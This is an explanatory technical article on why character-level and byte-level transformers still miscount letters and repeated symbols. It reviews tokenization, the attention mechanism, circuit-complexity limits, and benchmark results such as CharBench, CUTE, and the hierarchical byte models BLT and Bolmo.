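# Why character-level transformers still miscount letters and repeated symbols

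## Characters as input, and what counting requires

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of symbols into a sequence of vectors, revises those vectors through a stack of layers, and uses the result to predict the next symbol. Nearly all current large language models are transformers. Before text reaches the network, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which the network reads as single symbols. Most of these models are subword models, in which most tokens are pieces of words several characters long. A character-level model receives each character as its own token, and a byte-level model receives each byte.

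Character-level transformers receive every letter as input but can still miscount, especially when one symbol repeats many times or the string is long. Their errors must therefore arise after the tokenizer. People commonly blame the tokenizer when subword models miscount letters, such as the r's in "strawberry", because those models don't receive individual letters.

### What the model receives

"Strawberry" has ten letters, three of them r. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o splits the word into "st", "raw" and "berry". The older GPT-4 has a different tokenizer, which splits it into "str", "aw" and "berry", according to the web page *Tokenization*. Neither split follows spelling or meaning. Both come from byte-pair encoding, which starts with the 256 possible byte values and repeatedly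 merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches its planned size, typically 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). The network gets only the ID number of each token, so three numbers stand for the whole word, and nothing in the number for "berry" shows that the piece contains two r's.

A subword model can still learn how each token is spelled, even though its input doesn't contain individual letters. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reports a test in which GPT-4 correctly spelled 999 of 1,000 single-token words. But a subword model has to rely on learned spellings, while a character-level model receives the letters directly.

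A character-level model receives "strawberry" as ten tokens, one per letter, and every r has the same ID. A byte-level model also receives ten units, because UTF-8, the usual text encoding, stores an unaccented Latin letter as one byte. An "é" takes two bytes, so accented text has more bytes than letters. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, shows how a typing error changes the input. GPT-2's tokenizer turns "doctor" into one token and the misspelling "doctro" into two different ones, "doct" and "ro". In the byte-level model ByT5, the two words consist of the same six units, with the last two swapped.

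*Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (2026) distinguishes pure byte-level models from hierarchical ones, which take in bytes but do most of their computation on word-sized units.

### From ten letters to one vector

The standard computation, which Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, set out in full, begins with a lookup. Each token has an embedding, a learned vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers, and all three r's in "strawberry" get the same one. The model then adds a positional encoding, a vector that depends only on the place in the string. For the character $w_i$ at position $i$ the starting vector is

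$$x_i = E(w_i) + P(i).$$

The r's at positions 3, 8 and 9 thus start with a shared part and a part specific to their position. Without the positional part, a network has only what UT Austin's *Assignment 4* calls a "bag of characters". In this programming exercise, students build a small character-level transformer that counts letters.

Next comes attention, the only operation in the layer that moves information from one position to another. From its vector each position computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, by multiplication with three learned matrices. The score between positions $i$ and $j$ measures how well the query of one fits the key of the other, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

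$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{key}}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik})}.$$

The weights for each position are positive and sum to one, so position $i$ receives an average of the values $v_j$, weighted by $\alpha_{ij}$. A network that counts r's could, for instance, learn queries and keys that give high scores to every r and low scores to everything else.

Models that generate text also apply a causal mask, which sets the score to minus infinity wherever $j$ comes after $i$, so later characters get zero weight. In "strawberry", the first r can draw only on s, t and itself, the third r can draw on all three r's, and the final y can draw on the whole word. The model processes all positions at the same time, each with a different prefix of the string.

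The layer adds the attention output to the vector already at each position. This running sum is called the residual stream. A feed-forward part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), then processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets negative entries to zero, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. Since the MLP has no access to other positions, it cannot gather information about r's elsewhere in the text. It can transform what attention has gathered, for example from an average into something closer to a count.

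Real models also include layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard length. Kolaitis and Sengupta leave it out of their formulas and warn that it can drastically change what a transformer can compute, depending on how one models it. Proofs about counting often omit it too, which may be one reason when a proof and a trained model disagree.

After the last layer, a linear map turns the vector at the final position into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to choose its output, ideally "3" here. This step is called the read-out. The model can get the first token of the answer right only if that one vector contains what the network has worked out about the ten letters. A character-level model needs two outputs for a count of twelve, "1" and then "2". Small research models often have a simpler read-out that gives a single number or picks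 one of a few classes, so their errors can differ from those of a model that has to write its answer as text.

### The counting tasks

Much of the theory concerns a task that Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, call query count. The input is a sequence $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ and the last token doubles as the question: how often does this token occur in the sequence? In symbols,

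$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[x_i = x_n],$$

where the bracket contributes 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For "a a b b a c c d a" the answer is 4. The query counts itself, so the answer is never below 1, and anyone who puts the strawberry question in this form has to append an r to the word and expect 4.

Ordinary questions name the target letter separately from the word. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025), a large benchmark of questions about letters in words, writes the strawberry question as the program call count('r', 'strawberry'). The network must pick out the matching symbols from the others and state how many there were.

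In a run of a single symbol, such as "rrrrrrrr", every character matches, so there is nothing to pick out and the count is the length of the string. This is the easiest case for a program, but it poses a difficulty for a transformer because a run of 80 r's and a run of 81 contain the same kind of token and differ only in the number of copies and their positions. A finding about runs may not hold for mixed strings, or vice versa.

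Counting is also harder than finding. Yehudai and colleagues point out that a single attention head (one set of query, key and value matrices) can locate and extract one matching item in a context of any length. Finding one r is enough to establish that "strawberry" contains the letter, but to establish that it contains three, the network must gather evidence from every position and keep it exact enough to separate 3 from 2 and 4.

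A small network can learn this kind of counting. The UT Austin exercise uses strings of exactly 20 characters from an alphabet of 27, and the model must label each character with the number of times it has already occurred, up to a maximum of 2. For "strawberry", the correct labels would be 1 at the second r, 2 at the third, and 0 everywhere else. The instructors' reference model, with one or two layers and no layer normalization, exceeds 98 percent accuracy within a few minutes of training. This is an easy version of the problem because the strings are short and fixed in length, and the model never has to count past two.

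### A running tally and a fixed stack of layers

A person who counts the a's in "aababaa" goes through the string and adds one to a running total at every a, taking one step per character. Recurrent networks, an older design, have this procedure built in, since they read one symbol at a time and compute each new internal state from the previous state and the new symbol.

A transformer has no such loop. It processes all positions in parallel and updates the vector at each position only once per layer. A 30-layer network therefore updates each vector 30 times, whether the string has seven characters or seven thousand. Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, conclude from this that transformers cannot count by their internal computation alone.

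Fixed depth rules out a tally that advances by one item per layer once the string has more items than the network has layers, but it does not rule out every other way to count. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect proofs that transformers which answer directly fall inside a class of circuits named TC⁰, provided that numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. Circuits in this class have a constant number of stages and may contain majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. With enough constant ones or zeros added to its inputs, a majority gate can test whether at least $k$ of the original inputs are 1. A row of such gates, one for each possible $k$, yields the exact count in a few parallel stages. If precision stays constant while strings grow, the transformer falls into a weaker class, AC⁰, which provably cannot compute majority.

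An upper bound on what transformers can compute does not show that they can count, but Yehudai and colleagues supply a construction that does. They prove that one layer with one attention head can solve query count for inputs of any length if the embedding has at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has symbols. A character-level model easily meets that condition because its vocabulary has only a few dozen characters or 256 bytes. Zhang and colleagues also mention earlier work in which hand-set weights make a transformer count. Their better argument is that, in the experiments they cite, training does not find such weights unless the designers build in extra help. The dispute is therefore about what training finds and how exact the result stays, which arguments about depth alone cannot settle.

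A model can get the loop back by writing out intermediate steps, because each token it produces becomes input for another pass through the whole stack. If it writes "a 1, a 2, b 2, a 3", the text holds the running count of a's, and each pass only has to make a small update. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers that write out such steps are strictly more powerful than those that don't.

### Conditions to keep apart, and the logic of the control

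It is easy to support either the claim that transformers can count or the claim that they cannot if one is careless about the conditions. One condition is the length of the string, and another is whether that length occurred in training. A string of 21 characters is short, but the UT Austin model learns one positional vector for each of 20 positions and has none for the twenty-first. A model trained on strings of up to a thousand characters may handle 900 and still fail at 1,100.

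Results for direct answers and for written-out steps also have to be reported separately. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, a small subword model from 2024, on strings of a's and b's, with punctuation that made each letter its own token. When the model had to give the number of a's immediately, it was right 50.7 percent of the time for strings of 10 to 20 letters and 7.9 percent for 30 to 40. When it wrote out its steps, it was right 96.8 and 56.1 percent of the time for the same lengths.

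Asking how many r's are in "strawberry" is no longer much of a test. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the most advanced models answer correctly when asked directly, but that models from November 2025 still made mistakes when the question was changed slightly, such as by adding an r. It also reports signs that developers trained models on the original question.

Character-level models can be used to test whether tokenization is the only reason transformers miscount. If it were, a transformer that receives every character as a token would count correctly. If such a model still makes errors, there must be at least one other cause, although merging letters into tokens may well add errors in subword models.

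Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, applied this reasoning to existing subword models. They forced the tokenizer to split the tested word into single letters and decided in advance that a clear improvement would confirm the tokenizer explanation, while equal or worse accuracy would refute it. Accuracy did not improve, and they declared the explanation refuted. That conclusion is too strong, because these models had been trained on subword pieces and had rarely seen ordinary words split into letters. The unfamiliar format could have lowered accuracy as much as the visible letters raised it. Other researchers force the split by inserting spaces or dashes between the letters, but Uzan and Pinter object that the extra symbols add noise, lengthen the input and take it further from the training data. Using random strings doesn't solve the problem either, because tokenizers still group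 some of their characters. Across the tokenizers in *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of character-level reasoning, a token covers an average of 1.89 characters in a random string, compared with 3.17 in English.

*The Strawberry Problem* (Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues, 2025), contrary to Xu and Ma, attributes letter-counting failures to tokenization. It shows that small subword models learn which characters their tokens contain only slowly and late in training. But its 19 tasks are operations such as removing a letter or reversing a word, and none requires a count. The results therefore concern a subword model's access to letters and don't show what happens once that access is complete. A proper control needs a model that has learned from single characters or bytes from the start and keeps them separate in its inner layers as well as at the input.

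## Evidence that miscounting survives when every character is visible

Researchers have tried to separate tokenizer errors from counting errors in two ways. Some make every letter its own token and check whether accuracy rises. Others leave the input unchanged and check whether errors depend on how the tokenizer splits each word. Nearly all of them tested subword models from 2023 and 2024, which newer systems have since replaced. The accuracy figures are therefore out of date, but the differences between conditions still help show where the errors come from.

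### Forcing words into single letters

Xu and Ma drew 500 English words at random and asked nine chat models how often a given letter occurs in each. Eight were open models with 7 to 16 billion parameters, and the ninth was GPT-4o. With ordinary tokens, GPT-4o answered 82.4 percent of the questions correctly, and the open models between 27.2 and 60.8 percent. Forcing the words into single-letter tokens did not raise accuracy. Xu and Ma also inserted dashes, spaces or commas between the letters, and tried ten other alterations that break up familiar tokens, such as swapping two letters or shuffling them all. None of these changes helped every model.

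This test has little bearing on whether a model can count many occurrences of a letter, because the true counts ran only from 1 to 4, with a mean of 1.22. Every question asked about a letter that was in the word, so at least 77 percent of the correct answers must have been 1. A program that always replied "1" would have beaten all eight open models and come close to GPT-4o, or even passed it. The weaker models must therefore have miscounted many words in which the letter occurs just once. Llama 3, for instance, found two a's in "confusable".

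The wording of the question also made a large difference. Across six phrasings of the same question, Llama 3's accuracy ranged from 22.4 to 55.4 percent and GPT-4o's from 82.4 to 93.4 percent. Training helped more than splitting did. After Xu and Ma fine-tuned Llama 3 on 10,000 counting examples with written-out reasoning, its accuracy rose from 34.6 to 70.4 percent with the tokenizer unchanged, but it would still have scored higher by always answering "1".

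Xu and Ma anticipated the objection that subword models are not used to seeing words as single letters. They had the same models classify the sentiment of film reviews and short messages split into characters, and accuracy dropped only slightly. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) likewise concludes that subword models can understand unusual splits in their input, although they are very unlikely to produce such splits themselves. But a model can judge a review by recognizing its words, without keeping track of individual letters. *Broken Tokens?* also cites research suggesting that models can combine arbitrary token sequences into useful higher-level representations. If a model does this with the ten letters of "strawberry", its later layers may work with something close to the whole word, and the split will have changed less than it seems to.

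### What the errors depend on

Fu and colleagues compared words without changing the tokenization. They asked eight models to count every letter in each of 10,000 words, and marked a word wrong if any letter count was wrong. GPT-4o got 17 percent of the words wrong, and the four models with 7 to 11 billion parameters got 63 to 74 percent wrong.

Fu and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between errors and properties of the word, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Depending on the model, the correlation was 0.14 to 0.30 for the number of tokens and 0.40 to 0.59 for the number of letters. It was highest, at 0.45 to 0.72, for the number of letters minus the number of distinct letters, which measures repetition. "Unbelievable" has twelve letters and eight distinct ones, so its value is 4. How common the word was in ordinary text made almost no difference.

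They also compared letters that occur exactly twice in a word. Both copies can be in the same token, like the r's in "berry", or in different tokens, like the l's in "unbelievable", which GPT-4o's tokenizer splits into "un", "bel" and "ievable". The error rates were similar, though one would expect more errors when both copies share a token if tokens hid repeated letters. The models also rarely reported letters that a word did not contain. Fu and colleagues conclude that the models recognized the letters but failed to count them.

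They also mention another explanation that fits their data. Most letters occur in a given word once or not at all, so a model may have learned to answer with a typical small number. When a letter occurred once, most wrong answers were too high, and when it occurred two or three times, most were too low. A model that cannot add up its evidence would make such errors, and so would a model that guesses near the usual value without counting. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports this kind of guessing in small models. Versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, all released in 2024, scored close to the 33 percent expected from random answers, and closer analysis showed that the Llama and Qwen models used simple answering habits instead of counting.

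Xu and Ma found no clear effect of repetition when they held word length at 8 or 12 and varied the number of distinct letters. This seems to conflict with Fu and colleagues' results, since fewer distinct letters in a word of fixed length means more repeats. But Xu and Ma asked about only one letter per word, and in their main sample that letter usually occurred once. They did find that accuracy fell as words grew beyond ten letters.

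CharBench (Uzan and Pinter) tested seven models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-V3, on a much larger sample of 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters. On questions about a single letter, the models averaged 77.3 percent, ranging from 61.9 for Llama 3.3 70B to 89.5 for GPT-4o. On average, correct answers had a correlation of only −0.05 with the number of tokens, compared with −0.21 for word length and −0.31 for the true count, so accuracy fell as the letter occurred more often. GPT-4o showed the same order, with 0.01 for tokens, −0.10 for length and −0.34 for the true count. Llama 3.3 70B's errors instead depended on length and hardly at all on the true count.

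These correlations are modest. The true count accounts for roughly 9 percent of the variation between right and wrong answers (−0.31 squared is about 0.09). Accuracy also correlated weakly with the average number of characters per token (−0.14), though this may be partly because longer words tend to have longer tokens.

Uzan and Pinter also asked for the position of a letter's first or last occurrence. On these tasks, GPT-4o's accuracy depended more on the length of the token containing the letter (−0.25 and −0.26) than on any other property they measured. Their method can therefore detect an effect of tokenization, which makes the weak token effect in counting more credible. However, they had no equivalent measure for counting, because a repeated letter may be spread over several tokens.

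In a preprint of the same work, Uzan and Pinter report that the models tended to undercount, but that different models missed largely different words. When asked where a letter last occurs, however, most models other than GPT-4o missed many of the same words. Much of the counting error thus seems specific to each model.

Neither Fu and colleagues nor Uzan and Pinter could observe what happens when no letters are hidden inside tokens. They compared words split into two tokens with words split into three or four, and nearly all of these words still had at least some hidden letters. If tokenization made every word harder by the same amount, the correlation between difficulty and number of tokens would still be close to zero.

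### When separate letters help

Zhang and colleagues changed the input, as Xu and Ma did, but found a far larger effect of tokenization. Besides the strings of a's and b's with one token per letter, they gave GPT-4o mini the same strings in three other formats. In an unbroken string the tokenizer groups two to four letters into a token. With spaces or commas between them, the letters end up in separate tokens but often share one with the separator. The table gives the accuracies in percent for counting the a's, from 1,000 random strings per length range:

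| Format | 10–20 letters, direct | 10–20, with steps | 20–30, direct | 20–30, with steps | 30–40, direct | 30–40, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken string | 30.1 | 45.7 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| Spaces | 46.2 | 58.4 | 16.1 | 24.9 | 7.5 | 10.9 |
| Commas | 56.0 | 55.4 | 19.4 | 38.6 | 10.2 | 28.1 |
| One token per letter | 50.7 | 96.8 | 15.8 | 81.6 | 7.9 | 56.1 |

For the longest strings, giving each letter its own token raised accuracy from 2.0 to 56.1 percent when the model wrote out its steps. When it answered directly, accuracy rose from 6.4 to 7.9 percent. Zhang and colleagues estimated that random guessing would score 3 to 4 percent. In unbroken strings of more than 20 letters, writing out the steps made the answers less accurate.

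This pattern makes sense if counting requires both recognizing each letter and adding up the matches. Writing out the steps makes the adding easy. But if the next token is "abaa", the running count of a's has to go up by three, and a model that doesn't know how that token is spelled will add the wrong amount and carry the error to the end. Zhang and colleagues found that, for the longest strings, every wrong answer in the unbroken format was too low. With one token per letter, most wrong answers were too low by only one to three.

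When the model answers directly, it has to do all the adding inside its layers. It nearly always failed to do this on strings of 30 to 40 letters, so better access to the letters could hardly help. Xu and Ma's finding that splitting doesn't improve counting and Zhang and colleagues' finding that it does can therefore both be true.

The number of written steps does not fully explain the disagreement, because separate tokens also improved direct answers on strings of 10 to 20 letters, from 30.1 to 50.7 percent. The difference in test material probably accounts for much of the rest. Xu and Ma used real words, and a model can learn the spelling of common word pieces from its training text. It has had far less opportunity to learn the spelling of pieces like "abaa", so splitting them reveals more. The formats also differ in familiarity, since comma-separated lists are more common in ordinary text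 than words in bare letter tokens. Commas gave the best direct answers in all three length ranges.

Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they repeated the test with e's and z's. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they report only answers with written steps. Its accuracy on the longest strings was 50.6 percent when they were unbroken and 91.4 percent with commas. One token per letter gave slightly lower accuracy than commas, at 87.3 percent, perhaps because the extra punctuation made the written steps longer.

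Accuracy also depended on which letter the model had to count. In strings of 80 to 100 characters drawn evenly from z, b, r and e, with one token per letter, GPT-4o mini was right 61.6 percent of the time for z and 51.9 percent for e. Fu and colleagues also saw more errors on common letters, which they attributed to common letters repeating more often within words. That cannot explain the difference here, because all four letters occurred about equally often. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the vectors of common letters carry more unrelated information, as "a" does because it is also a word. If so, the model acquired this problem in training, and showing it every letter separately does not remove it.

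Zhang and colleagues present their results as evidence against the tokenizer, but the last row of their table shows that errors remain even when each letter has its own token. On the longest strings, nearly all direct answers were still wrong, as were almost half of those with written steps. Some of these errors may be due to the model's training on subwords. Measuring how many would require a model trained only on characters.

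### A small character-level model that counts

The UT Austin exercise uses a very small character-level transformer. The model labels each character with the number of times it has appeared earlier, using 2 for "two or more", and it outputs all the labels without writing out intermediate steps.

Students need more than 95 percent per-character accuracy to pass. At 98 percent, about the level of the instructors' own model, roughly a third of the strings would still contain an error if errors were independent. An accuracy of 98 percent is still well above guessing. In the instructors' example, "i like movies a lot" followed by a space, a model that always answered 0 would get 11 of the 20 labels right.

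In a practice version of the task, the model counts how often each character occurs both before and after its position, so every copy of a letter in the string gets the same label. The instructors expect a single layer with no position information to reach at least 85 percent accuracy on this version.

The exercise covers a tiny range of counts, but it overlaps with the range in which the large models made errors. Fu and colleagues' models made far more errors once a letter occurred twice, whereas a network with one or two layers can learn to distinguish between zero, one, and two or more earlier occurrences. A general inability of transformers to count therefore can't explain failures on such small numbers. Subword tokens could be responsible, or too little training on the task, since the small network trains only on counting and a chat model learns to count letters incidentally. The models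 differ in both respects, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right. The exercise also doesn't test whether the small network could distinguish 12 occurrences from 13.

### The missing test on byte-level language models

A more informative control would be to ask counting questions of a language model trained on bytes at large scale. Several such models exist, including ByT5, the Byte Latent Transformer, EvaByte, H-Net and Bolmo. A search found no direct letter-counting scores for these five, and as far as published results show, nobody has run this control at scale.

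The nearest substitute is spelling. *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (2022) found that ByT5 spelled words far better than T5 and mT5, which are subword models of similar design. This held even when the researchers froze the part of the network that reads the input, so ByT5 must keep the identity of the letters in its internal vectors. The advantage shrinks as subword models get larger. PaLM, a subword model with 540 billion parameters, spelled more than 99 percent of English words correctly after 20 examples. But spelling only requires a model to produce one letter after another, not to combine them into a total, which is the step where GPT-4o mini's direct answers failed.

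Published scores for the Byte Latent Transformer and Bolmo on CUTE, a benchmark of letter manipulations such as inserting a character into a word, leave the same gap. Filling it would take little compute. *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* compares byte-level and subword models of roughly 100 and 400 million parameters that Edman and Fraser trained from scratch on English text. Their longest training run took about five days on one graphics processor, and their code is public. Someone could train the same models on counting questions with answers well above three and compare direct answers with written-out steps.

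## Byte-level models that merge characters inside the network

A text has at least four times as many bytes as subword tokens, and a pure byte-level model runs every layer on all of those bytes. To save computation, a hierarchical byte-level model runs a few layers on the bytes and then merges neighboring bytes into longer units, usually called patches. Most of its layers work on the patches, and a last group expands the result back into bytes. The network therefore does some of the grouping that a tokenizer would otherwise do beforehand.

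### From bytes to patches and back

Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, describe a model of this kind, BLT for short, with up to 8 billion parameters. A separate small language model first reads the text and estimates how hard each byte is to predict. If it gives byte $v$ the probability $p_i(v)$ at position $i$, the uncertainty there is the entropy

$$H_i = -\sum_v p_i(v)\log p_i(v).$$

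A new patch starts where $H_i$ exceeds a threshold. In the version for the largest model, it starts where $H_i$ rises sharply from one byte to the next. The first letters of a word are usually the hardest to predict, so many patches begin where words begin. Patches average about 4.5 bytes.

Each byte then gets its own embedding, plus an embedding for each group of three to eight bytes that ends at its position. The vector for the y in "strawberry" therefore reflects "rry", "erry" and "berry" before the first layer runs. A small transformer, the local encoder, processes these byte vectors. Between its layers, each patch gets information from its bytes through cross-attention, in which the patch supplies the query and its bytes supply the keys and values.

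The patch vectors go into the latent transformer, which has most of the layers and does not process individual bytes. A small local decoder then reverses the cross-attention, so that each byte position draws on the patch vectors, and predicts the next byte. The decoder also receives the local encoder's byte vectors, which bypass the latent transformer.

In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted a subword model, Olmo 3, into a byte-level one. They kept Olmo's transformer as the deep middle part and trained a boundary predictor to cut the text into patches where Olmo's tokenizer would. The predictor is correct for more than 99 percent of bytes. One layer processes the bytes before they are merged, and the vector at the last byte of each patch then represents the whole patch. That vector includes Olmo's old embedding for the longest token ending at that byte. Four more byte-level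 layers follow the deep part. All five byte-level layers are recurrent layers, not attention layers, so Bolmo is only partly a transformer.

### Where single letters get out of reach

Suppose the patch boundaries in "strawberry" fall where GPT-4's tokenizer puts them, giving "str", "aw" and "berry". The first layers work on ten vectors and the deep layers on three. No attention head in the deep layers can pick out one r in "berry", because the whole patch has a single key and a single value. To count the r's in the deep layers, the network would need patch vectors that encode the counts 1, 0 and 2, and would then have to add them.

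A patch vector can hold that information, but only if the few layers before the merger have learned to put it there, and predicting ordinary text does little to train them to do this. The byte-level layers at the end of the network can still use the separate letters, but there are few of these layers, and they would have to do most of the counting.

Long runs of one symbol could make the problem worse. Pagnoni and colleagues noticed that patches grew longer in repetitive text, because repeated material is easy to predict. In a run of 80 r's, BLT may well put dozens of them into one patch, whose vector would then have to encode their exact number. From the eighth r onward, every r in the run also starts with the same vector, because all the byte groups ending there contain only r's. These points about long runs are inferences from BLT's design, and Pagnoni and colleagues did not test such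 runs.

### What CUTE measures

The usual test of how well these models handle letters is CUTE (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024), a set of 14 subtasks. In two of them, the model spells out a word or puts a spelled-out word back together. In others, it decides whether a word contains a given letter, or which of two words is spelled more like a third. In the editing subtasks, it inserts, deletes, substitutes or swaps letters, for example by adding a b after every e in "there". Except for spelling, each letter task has a counterpart for whole words, which helps distinguish trouble with letters from trouble with the instruction. Guessing scores 50 percent on the containment and similarity questions and 0 on the rest.

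None of the subtasks in CUTE requires a model to count how many times a letter occurs. The closest is the containment question, which tests whether a letter occurs at least once. Insertion, deletion and substitution require a model to find every copy of a letter, but it can handle them one at a time as it writes the new word, without keeping a total. CUTE therefore tests access to letters, which counting needs, but not the ability to add up the matches. Low scores are also hard to interpret, because a model can find the right letters and still fail to write the edited word, whereas the answer to a counting question is only a digit or two.

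BLT averaged 54.1 percent on CUTE, against 27.5 for a version of Meta's subword model Llama 3 that Pagnoni and colleagues trained on the same data. BLT scored 99.9 on both spelling tasks but only 7.6 on inserting letters and 11.5 on swapping them. On whether a word contains a given letter, it scored 55.9, not much better than chance. So the model could spell out almost any test word but could rarely use those letters to make a judgment about the whole word. The comparison with Llama 3 is less informative because Llama 3 scored 0.0 on whether a word contains a given letter. A score that far below chance suggests that it didn't answer in the expected form, and Pagnoni and colleagues acknowledge that better prompts might have helped the subword models.

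Bolmo scored 78.6 on CUTE and the original Olmo 3 scored 56.9, but most of that difference came from extra training. Minixhofer and colleagues had added about 75 million tokens of CUTE-style exercises to the training data, using words that don't occur in the test. When they trained the subword Olmo 3 further on the same data, it reached 72.9. The extra training therefore accounts for 16 points of the difference, and the change to bytes for less than 6.

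Minixhofer and colleagues trained a smaller Bolmo, with about 1 billion parameters, in two stages. In the first, they left the deep layers unchanged and taught the new layers to supply them with vectors like those of the old subword tokens. The model then scored 28.8 on CUTE, hardly more than the 27.5 of the subword model it came from. After they trained all the layers together in the second stage, it scored 60.0. This suggests that byte input did little for CUTE while the merger was still imitating subword tokens, although the second stage also gave the model more practice on the exercises.

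Models that don't merge bytes don't always score well either. EvaByte, which Minixhofer and colleagues list among the models that process bytes without pooling them, scored 50.8 in their evaluation, slightly below BLT's 52.3 and also below the original Olmo 3. These models differ in size, training text and many other ways, so comparing their scores cannot isolate the effect of merging.

### The same network with and without merging

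*Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* comes closer to isolating the effect of where a network works on bytes. Edman and Fraser gave their small models of each size the same training text and varied which parts of the network worked on bytes. The 12-layer models saw 1 billion words, and the 24-layer models saw 4 billion. A word-level layer processes only the positions of spaces and similar separators, and all other positions pass through unchanged. Every hierarchical model begins and ends with at least one byte-level layer.

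After this general training, each model practiced 12 of the CUTE subtasks, with 500 examples of each. In "pure" training, these examples were all it saw. In "diluted" training, they made up 1 percent of a larger body of ordinary text, which is closer to the way a language model picks up such skills. The table shows the CUTE scores of the main 12-layer models in percent, with speed and memory relative to the pure byte-level model:

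| 12-layer model | CUTE, pure training | CUTE, diluted training | Training speed | Generation speed | Training memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure byte-level | 94.0 | 31.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 byte-level layer, 6 word-level, 5 byte-level | 78.5 | 23.0 | 1.48 | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Mid-8: 2 byte-level, 8 word-level, 2 byte-level | 27.1 | 14.0 | 1.76 | 1.63 | 0.54 |
| Mid-10: 1 byte-level, 10 word-level, 1 byte-level | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.17 | 1.93 | 0.42 |
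| Mid-10 with byte-level attention | 64.0 | 23.9 | 1.31 | 1.28 | 0.58 |
| Mid-10 with byte-level MLPs | 1.4 | 3.8 | 1.43 | 1.35 | 0.84 |
| Subword | 35.5 | 23.1 | 2.21 | 2.81 | 0.92 |

Mid-10 trains more than twice as fast as the pure byte-level model and needs less than half the memory, but it fails CUTE completely. This failure hardly shows on three general language benchmarks, where Mid-10 averaged 39.8 percent and the pure byte-level model averaged 41.2 percent.

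To find out which part of a layer matters more, Edman and Fraser split the ten middle layers of Mid-10 into attention and MLP. Let $C$ stand for a part that works on bytes and $W$ for one that works on words, with $a$ for attention and $f$ for the MLP. The three versions are then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Mid-10:}\quad & (C_aC_f)\,(W_aW_f)^{10}\,(C_aC_f)\\
\text{with byte-level attention:}\quad & (C_aC_f)\,(C_aW_f)^{10}\,(C_aC_f)\\
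\text{with byte-level MLPs:}\quad & (C_aC_f)\,(W_aC_f)^{10}\,(C_aC_f).
\end{aligned}$$

Byte-level attention raised the score after pure training from 0.0 to 64.0, whereas byte-level MLPs raised it only to 1.4. Edman and Fraser conclude that attention matters more, which is plausible because only attention moves information between positions. With byte-level MLPs alone, the network transforms each letter's vector ten more times, but the letter receives no information from other letters in any of those ten layers. Byte-level attention lets letters exchange information in every layer, even though the MLPs skip most letters. Byte-level MLPs still make a difference, since the model with only byte-level attention remained 30 points behind the pure byte-level model.

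Mid-10 scored 0.0 even on the yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give about 50 percent, so it cannot have been producing valid answers. The version with byte-level MLPs also scored 0.0 on those questions after pure training. Both models failed to learn the answer format as well as the task itself. The experiment therefore shows that byte-level attention makes these tasks much easier to learn from 500 examples, but the gap in scores is a poor measure of how much letter information the merger destroys.

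Results from the larger models support this milder reading. With 24 layers, every hierarchical design scored between 87.5 and 96.3 after pure training, close to the pure byte-level model's 97.5. Merging did not stop them from learning to handle letters, though all of them had at least six full byte-level layers and Mid-10 has only two. The scores were further apart after diluted training, with the pure byte-level model at 55.8 and the hierarchical ones between 17.8 and 51.2. The design that most resembles BLT and Bolmo, with one byte-level layer, 18 word-level layers and five more byte-level layers, scored lowest. The subword model scored higher than that design, at 33.1.

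Edman and Fraser recommend spreading the byte-level layers through the network as a compromise. A 24-layer model built this way, with 18 word-level layers, scored 91.8 after pure training and 44.3 after diluted training. It trained about twice as fast as the pure byte-level model and used less than half the memory. They also report that this design gained 55.4 points when they enlarged the model and its training text, far more than the BLT-like design did. However, their summary and complete results disagree about which of two 12-layer models scored 37.8 after pure training and which scored 10.2. If the complete results are right, the gain is about 42 points.

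The scores most relevant to counting are again those on whether a word contains a letter. The 12-layer pure byte-level model answered this question perfectly after pure training, but was right only 64.8 percent of the time after diluted training. Doubling the number of layers and quadrupling the text raised the diluted score to just 65.6 percent. So a network that keeps every letter separate in all its layers can still be weak at detecting whether a letter is present, which is a simpler task than counting.

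### Subword models that fall back to bytes

Edman and Fraser cite another finding in favor of byte-level processing, from *EXECUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2025), a version of CUTE that covers eight languages and leaves out the similarity questions. One of the languages is Amharic, whose script is so rare in training text that tokenizers have hardly any tokens for it and fall back to bytes, using about three tokens per character. Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary subword model, averaged 96.4 percent in Amharic and 75.2 percent in English. Smaller models scored lower than Llama in Amharic. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 averaged 80.5 percent and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 averaged 41.9 percent.

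One possible explanation for the Amharic result is that the deep layers have better access to the characters, because every layer works on the bytes. Edman and colleagues instead suspect that low proficiency in the language helps the model. Models tend to write real words, which makes errors more likely when the correct answer is a nonword such as "thebreb".

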